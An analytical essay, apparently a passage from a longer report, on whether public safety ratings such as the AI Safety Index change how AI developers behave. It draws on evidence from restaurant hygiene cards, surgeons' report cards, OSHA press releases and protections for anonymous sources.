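Encode is a small nonprofit that campaigned for SB 53. In October 2025 its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company demanded his private messages about the bill, among other things. NBC News found that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits. One was the Midas Project, which tracks changes that AI companies make to their safety policies. OpenAI asked the project's founder, Tyler Johnston, for communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the company's restructuring.

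OpenAI gave a different account of the subpoenas. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company from restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief on his side. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups had joined Musk's campaign and that this raised fair questions about who was funding them and whether they were coordinating. He also said that subpoenas are routine in lawsuits and that deputies often deliver them. Encode and the Midas Project both denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

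It is ordinary to ask who funds a group that has joined a lawsuit, but it is harder to justify asking for all its conversations with journalists and former employees, because that threatens the sources a watchdog depends on. Johnston also said that insurers had turned his group down, and that one of them cited the dispute. This could have happened even if he had handed over no documents.

A group that receives such a subpoena can ask a judge to narrow or cancel it, but has to pay a lawyer to do so. California also has a law against suits that aim to punish speech, which lets a defendant ask for an early dismissal and recover its legal costs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published critical research on hate speech on X, used this law successfully after X sued it in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that X was "punishing the Defendants for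 their speech". But the law is designed for lawsuits and is less suited to a subpoena sent to someone who is not being sued. A shared legal fund for raters would probably help more, since it would make demands for documents less threatening to small groups.

### Anonymous reviews of employers

When laws and policies can't fully protect critics, critics can hide their identities, but this can make their reviews less helpful. The best evidence comes from Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers anonymously. *What's the Inside Scoop?* (2023), by the economists Jason Sockin and Aaron Sojourner, found that job seekers consider negative reviews more helpful than positive ones, but that negative reviews are riskier to write. People who wrote them were more likely to leave out details such as their job title, and readers found reviews without these details less helpful. Fear of retaliation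 therefore makes negative reviews both less common and less specific.

Law can change how much people are willing to write. Sockin, Sojourner and Evan Starr found that after California, Illinois and New Jersey limited the use of non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct, workers there left more negative reviews and employers' ratings differed more. Some firms had looked as good as others only because their staff could not talk. Safety ratings of AI developers could change in the same way if nobody had to sign such an agreement.

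The same trade-off is worse for complaints about AI developers. A complaint about rude managers needs little detail to be useful, but "the company skipped its tests" is useful only if the reader knows which test, which model and when. Each of these details narrows the list of people who could have written the complaint. Without those details, a rater can't tell whether the writer is an employee, a rival or a prankster.

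### An intermediary who knows the source

The middle way between named and anonymous ratings is for an intermediary to know its sources' names but not reveal them. eBay did this with its star ratings, showing sellers only an average.

However, a court can force an intermediary to identify the people it protects. In 2022 an American judge ordered Glassdoor to identify people who had written harsh reviews of Zuru, a New Zealand toy company that wanted to sue them for defamation. An intermediary should therefore keep as little identifying information as possible. It could confirm that a person works for the developer, record only that it did so, and delete the name. Lawyers and journalists have more legal protection as intermediaries, since legal privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer in confidence, and California protects reporters who refuse to name a source.

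Even a perfect intermediary can't protect a source if the reported fact reveals who they are. Suppose a seller has ten five-star ratings and an eleventh buyer gives one star. The average drops from 5.00 to 4.64, and if there was only one sale that week, the seller knows who gave the rating. With 500 earlier five-star ratings, the average would fall only to 4.99. Similarly, perhaps only four people know that an AI company skipped a safety test. If the company picks one of them at random to blame, the source has a 25% risk of being chosen. An employee willing to accept a risk of no more than 5% would need at least 20 people to have known. The company can also do much better than guess by looking up who opened the relevant file.

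The statistician Stanley Warner introduced a method in 1965 for protecting people who answer embarrassing survey questions. In one version, a rater asks 40 employees whether they saw the company skip a test. Each employee privately tosses a coin, then answers "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't prove that the person saw anything. If nobody saw a skipped test, there will be about 20 yeses, give or take three. If 20 people saw one, there will be about 30, and the rater will know that something is wrong. If only four saw one, there will be about 22, which could easily be chance, so the rater could not tell that anyone had seen one.

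A rater can protect the identity of a single witness by making the finding vaguer ("at least one leading developer skipped a test it claimed to have run"), but then no company's reputation suffers. The rater can also wait until more people know about the problem or the witness has left, but the finding may then come too late to matter.

A rater should probably use a tip only to decide where to look. If it asks every developer each year for a dated log of the tests behind each published claim, it can examine one entry more closely without revealing that anyone spoke, and the proof comes from the company's own records. It has to ask every question every year, including those with boring answers, because a question that first appears after a tip points to the source.

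This requires access, and evaluators who work inside a company have the most. Six METR staff talk to Anthropic's employees every day, which also gives a source some cover because such conversations are normal. OpenAI requires Apollo to tell the company when an employee without clearance approaches it, which removes that cover. An employee who knows something that only four people know would be unwise to approach Apollo.

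## What a poor rating costs an AI developer

Even if nobody punishes the people who report a broken promise, the company that broke it loses nothing unless someone it depends on responds. Economists have found that published grades changed how restaurants, surgeons and workplaces behaved, though the change among surgeons seems to have harmed the sickest patients.

### Restaurant hygiene cards

Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years before diners could see the results. In November 1997 a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county's governing board voted unanimously to make restaurants post a grade card in the window, and the rule took effect on 16 January 1998.

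Inspectors were already scoring kitchens before restaurants displayed grade cards, so Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, could measure the effect of making the results public. They combined three years of inspection scores with tax records on the sales of 13,544 restaurants and with hospital admissions across California. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had no effect on its sales. After the cards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than one with a B. Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

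Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited that fall in illness in 61% of the adoption debates it identified.

The finding that restaurant grade cards reduced food poisoning in Los Angeles was probably wrong. Ho and colleagues were designing a trial of grades around Seattle when they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuated too much to reveal even a 20% effect. They collected decades more data for California and found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by eggs from a single ranch, had hit Southern California before Los Angeles adopted the cards, and that cases were already falling when the cards arrived. Between 1997 and 1999, reported salmonella fell by 41%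 in Los Angeles County and by 46% in neighbouring Orange County, which had no cards. When the team applied the original method to the rest of Southern California, as though those counties had introduced cards, they found an equally large "effect".

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, a reply to a paper of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant, and suggested that the grade cards might have helped there too. That could explain similar falls after 1998, but not a decline that began across the region years earlier.

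Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and sales, so diners probably did respond to the cards, and restaurants to the diners. Nobody has shown that fewer people fell ill. Ratings of AI developers could likewise lead to better grades, and more business for the companies that earn them, without making models safer. Grades can also rise without real improvement. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's other research found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

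### Surgeons' report cards

New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for heart bypass operations in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons who examined the patients knew things the adjustment left out. Surgeons could therefore improve their figures by declining to operate on the patients most likely to die.

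In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) tested whether they did so, comparing trends in the two states with trends elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. They looked at elderly bypass patients, whom surgeons could select, and elderly patients admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whom nobody could select. They used each patient's hospital costs in the previous year as a measure of illness. After the report cards appeared, this measure fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in the two states, relative to other states, but showed no such fall among heart attack patients.

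Surgeons performed more bypasses than before, but only healthier patients got the extra operations, and they benefited little. Among patients who had already been in hospital the year before their heart attack, the share who returned with heart failure within a year rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%, and the share who had another heart attack rose by about 0.5 points, from 5.5%. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the four years or less that their data cover. The one clear benefit was that teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill.

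Anyone reading the report cards would have missed the harm, because deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point among patients who had a bypass. Earlier studies had looked only at those patients and attributed the drop to better surgery.

AI developers can also choose what goes into their figures by skipping tests they expect to fail, inviting fewer outside testers, or keeping a troubling model for internal use, where public raters cannot test it. Raters could guard against this as Dranove and colleagues did, by measuring a group that the company doesn't select. They could ask about every model a company trained above a certain size that year, including those it never released, and list the tests missing for each.

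### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect only a tiny fraction of the workplaces it regulates. In 2009 it began sending a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when an inspection ended in a fine above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most of the country. A company fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, so comparing what happened around each is close to a randomised experiment.

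*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to estimate how a press release affected other employers. Workplaces in the same industry within about five kilometres committed 73% fewer violations afterwards. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release did. Workers also suffered fewer injuries. Slides on the same study (Johnson, 2022) show smaller effects as far as 50 kilometres away.

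Bad publicity had a larger effect on employers where local newspapers were strong, and a much larger one where unions were strong. Where unions were weak, employers did not improve at all, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Johnson thinks employers complied to avoid costly responses from their workers, who can use bad publicity only if they have some bargaining power.

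Customers sometimes responded too. Starbucks stopped doing business with a flavourings maker a week after a press release described safety violations there, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy.

Some employers may simply have learned from the release that OSHA was imposing large fines. But fear of fines alone would not obviously depend on unions, and a former head of OSHA said company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about the press release than the fine.

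### What the effective grades had in common

| Published grade | Source of the evidence | Who responded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygiene cards, Los Angeles | County inspectors | Diners | Higher scores; no proven fall in illness |
| Bypass death rates, New York and Pennsylvania | Hospital records, adjusted by the state | Surgeons, hospitals and some patients | Surgeons avoided sick patients |
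| OSHA press releases | Federal inspectors | Workers, and at least one large customer | Fewer violations and injuries nearby |
| AI Safety Index | Mostly the companies' own publications | The press; others are harder to trace | Some companies published more, and four weakened their pause pledges |

In the first three cases, the evidence came from a government with the power to inspect or demand records. In *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025), Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, complains that AI companies face less regulation than a New York sandwich shop, which cannot open until an inspector has checked its kitchen. That comparison also points to a weakness of his own index, which rates companies without inspecting them.

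OSHA's releases also named the employer and described what inspectors had found, so readers knew what to demand. An employee or customer can learn very little from an overall grade of C about what the company should change. The surgeons' report cards were specific too, but surgeons could improve their figures by turning patients away, while an employer near a factory named in a release could hardly choose what an inspector would look at.

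### Who could respond to a grade for AI safety

Consumers could cancel a subscription or switch to a rival over a poor grade, but only if they saw it. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study done with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut people's intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got one were less likely to get another. Grades for AI developers appear in reports and news stories, not on the page where people sign up for a chatbot. If 5% of a developer's customers saw its grade and 12% of those left, it would lose 0.6% of its customers. That estimate may be too high, since diners were protecting their own health and most chatbot users would be protecting strangers.

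Business customers have more power because each one spends more. They could require a minimum grade in their contracts, or ask a supplier to explain a bad finding before they renew. Starbucks may have dropped its supplier because customers could have blamed Starbucks for the supplier's conduct. A bank faces a similar risk if its chatbot misleads people, but hardly any if the developer skipped a safety test. Contracts or calls for tender that mention a rating would be good evidence that buyers use it, and a rater could ask large buyers for examples.

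If Johnson is right about workers, staff and recruits may be the audience that developers fear most. Few AI researchers have a union, but developers compete to hire the best of them, which gives those researchers individual bargaining power. In 2024, OpenAI released former staff from its exit agreements soon after a journalist revealed them. The story that prompted this was about a particular clause, which staff could check against their own papers. A fall in a rating from C+ to C would have given them much less to raise with a manager. To find out whether ratings affect hiring, a rater could survey people who had offers from several developers, asking first why they chose as they did and only then about the ratings.

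Investors and insurers care about safety when a lack of it costs them money. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against OpenAI, Google and others, which allege that chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves. An insurer could reasonably charge more to a company with a bad record on such harms. It has less reason to care whether a company keeps a pledge to pause, because a catastrophe large enough to trigger the pledge could cause losses beyond the limits of any policy. The savings from a good rating may also be too small to influence a developer. If a developer pays $50 million a year for liability cover, a 10% discount for a good grade would save it $5 million. If a new model brings in $500 million a month, delaying it by one week would cost about $115 million.

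Governments could do the most. A regulator with few staff could use low marks to decide which company to examine first, and the institute has made this easier by listing, for each domain, the related provisions of laws in California, New York and Illinois and of the EU's code of practice. But governments have other aims, some of which conflict with a rater's. According to the institute, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its release, on national security grounds, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two best grades in the index, but the orders were about what their models could do, so better grades would probably not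 have helped.

The press responds most reliably. Kulp's headline said that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had earned some of the worst grades possible. An Axios headline in July 2026 said that "AI companies" were retreating from safety pledges but named none of them, and a story about a whole industry gives customers no reason to switch from one company to another. The article also warned readers, fairly, that the institute is a campaigner and that its panel includes people who share its concerns.

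### What changed between editions

Tegmark has said that the index influences companies directly. In December 2025 he told Kulp that the industry had begun to take it more seriously, and gave Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. In July 2026 he told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half the companies had answered it, after little or no interest at first. Neither article quotes a company saying it changed something because of a grade, or mentions a customer, investor or recruit who acted on one.

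The number of companies answering the survey did not grow between the two editions. It was five of eight in December and five of nine in July. But the American companies that answered were different, and so were some of their scores:

| Company | Score, December 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Change | Rank | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | 1st, then 1st | Both times |
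| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | 2nd, then 2nd | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | 3rd, then 3rd | Both times |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | 4th, then 7th | Only in December |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | 6th, then 4th | Only in July |

Meta appears to have responded to the index. It had been the only American company not to answer the survey, and then it answered, published a more detailed safety framework and rose two places. But it would have risen two places even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai both fell below that. Legal deadlines may also explain the new framework. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

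The survey doesn't explain xAI's fall either, since leaving it blank directly lowers a company's score by only about 0.07 points if the indicators count equally. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and they gave it an F for current harms, the domain with the two new indicators. A company that stops caring about safety may also stop answering questions about it, so the blank survey may be a result of the decline.

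The pause pledges are a harder test of whether the index holds companies to what they say. The four companies with the best grades weakened or dropped theirs while the institute was grading them. The experts wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but it barely affected the scores. Anthropic dropped its main commitment and lost 0.01 points overall. Even if the experts had cut its grade for safety frameworks by a full letter, from B- to C-, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.17, and it would still have led OpenAI by 0.21. A company that cares about its rank loses even less by dropping a promise if its closest competitors drop theirs too.

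Mistral's reply to its failing grade suggests that some companies may not want a better one. Mistral argued that customers should choose their own safety controls. It also told Axios that letting a handful of companies decide "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone else would be a risk, and that open models under independent scrutiny were the check on that power. Outsiders can examine a model they can download much more closely than one kept on a company's servers. But this does not show what Mistral tested before release, and the company cannot take back a model once it is public. The reply still makes commercial sense, because customers who choose Mistral for control over their models may see an F from a group that wants stricter rules as a recommendation.

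### Telling cause from coincidence

To show that a rating caused a change, a rater would need to know what companies would have done without it. For example, Google may have published its whistleblowing policy to prepare for California's frontier AI law, to respond to the index, or both. That law, passed in autumn 2025, requires large developers to give staff an anonymous reporting channel. The institute's reviewers have since found that Google DeepMind's record does not match its policy, so it is also unclear how much publishing the policy changed inside the company.

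An experiment could largely settle whether public grades change what AI developers do. A rater could list 20 useful practices that few developers follow, include ten chosen at random in its public grades, and secretly track the other ten. Nine companies would then have 90 opportunities to adopt a graded practice and 90 to adopt an ungraded one. If they took 23 of the graded opportunities within a year and nine of the ungraded ones, chance would be an unlikely explanation, even though decisions within one company are not fully independent. Laws and scandals would affect both groups of practices about equally. The rater would have to leave ten useful practices out of its grades for a year, which seems a small sacrifice for the answer.

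The experiment would still show only that companies adopt what raters score. To find out whether companies become safer, the rater would also have to track outcomes it doesn't score, as Ho and colleagues did when they examined illnesses as well as inspection scores.

### Better paperwork

A developer can often raise its grade by writing a better document. Two of the four governance indicators in the index cover a whistleblowing policy's transparency and quality, while one covers how the company has treated people who spoke up. If the experts weight the four indicators equally, a company that improves its policy from an F to a B on the first two gains 0.25 points overall without changing how it treats employees. Meta gained slightly less than that in seven months.

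The experts correct for this to some extent. They thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Their criticism relied on a case that newspapers had reported, so a company that retaliated quietly would keep the marks for its policy.

A detailed published commitment still has some value, because employees can quote it, outsiders can check the company against it, and California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. A rater could give a new document only part of the credit at first, and the rest after a year if the company can show records that it followed the document. Companies would then gain little from polishing a policy just before the grading.

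### The best of a poor field

When all the companies score poorly, the top-ranked one can advertise its rank and leave out its grade. Anthropic could truthfully say it ranked first for AI safety, which would give customers a better impression than its grade of C+.

*Incomplete Disclosure* studied restaurants that could choose whether to display their hygiene grades. The better A restaurants often did not display theirs, while the weaker A and stronger B restaurants did so to stand out. If developers behave similarly, those that advertise their ratings most will be the ones customers would otherwise have thought ordinary, so the advertising will be weak evidence of safety.

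A rater could allow companies to use its name only if they print the grade and the date beside the rank. It could also publish a fixed standard next to the scores to show how far the leader falls short. Advertising a high rank also helps, because a company that has told its customers it is the safest has more to lose if it drops to third. But this discourages only conduct that would lower the company's rank, so it doesn't help when the leading companies all get worse together, as the pause pledges showed they can.

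### Shared blame

Many people think of "AI companies" as one group, so a scandal at one developer damages them all. Suppose a company gains 100 by breaking a promise, but is certain to be exposed, which destroys 180 worth of goodwill. If that company bears the whole loss, breaking the promise is not worthwhile. If the public blames all nine leading developers equally, the offender loses only 20 and still gains more than it loses, while the eight honest companies lose the other 160.

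Ratings of individual companies are a good remedy for this. Restaurants in a franchised chain share a name, so the owner of one outlet can neglect hygiene while the others share the damage to the chain's reputation. The Transparency Policy Project reports that hygiene grades improved franchised outlets in Los Angeles, perhaps because each one now displayed its own grade. Johnson's result also suggests that bad publicity for one company can lead its neighbours to improve, if they expect to be named next. For that to work, a rater has to name the company that broke its word and say which companies kept theirs, which a headline about the whole industry doesn't do.

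### If most users never check

Most users will never read a safety rating, but it can still work if enough customers respond to it. A company that could gain 100 by breaking a promise, with a 60% chance of exposure and a discount factor of 0.9, will keep its word only if exposure would cut its profit by at least 18.5 per period. If its customers bring in a profit of 60 per period, about 31% of them would have to leave and stay away. That is a lot to expect of consumers acting individually, but a few large business customers could account for as much profit.

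Users may also not need to examine the companies themselves. *Trust AI Regulation? Discerning Users Are Vital to Build Trust and Effective AI Regulation* (2024), by Zainab Alalawi and colleagues, uses evolutionary game theory, which models how successful strategies spread through a population by imitation. The model includes developers who build safe or unsafe systems, regulators who do their job well or badly, and users who decide whether to trust the systems. In the model, good regulation and safe development can both spread if users trust the systems only when regulators are effective, provided that regulation does not cost too much. Regulators have little reason to do their job well when users trust blindly.

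Users in this model have to judge only the regulators, which is much easier than judging an AI system. If this result applied to ratings, customers could ignore the details of each grade as long as they knew which raters were good. But the model assumes that users can tell an effective regulator from an ineffective one, and that they suffer the harm themselves if they trust an unsafe system. Neither assumption is safe for the most important AI dangers. The model's regulators can also penalise unsafe developers, whereas a public rater can only criticise them. And strategies that spread by imitation need time and repeated failures to learn from, so users could not learn this way from a catastrophe.

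Raters could address the first assumption by publishing their old grades every year next to what the companies went on to do. A journalist or purchasing manager could then judge a rater's record in a few minutes, without knowing anything about AI.
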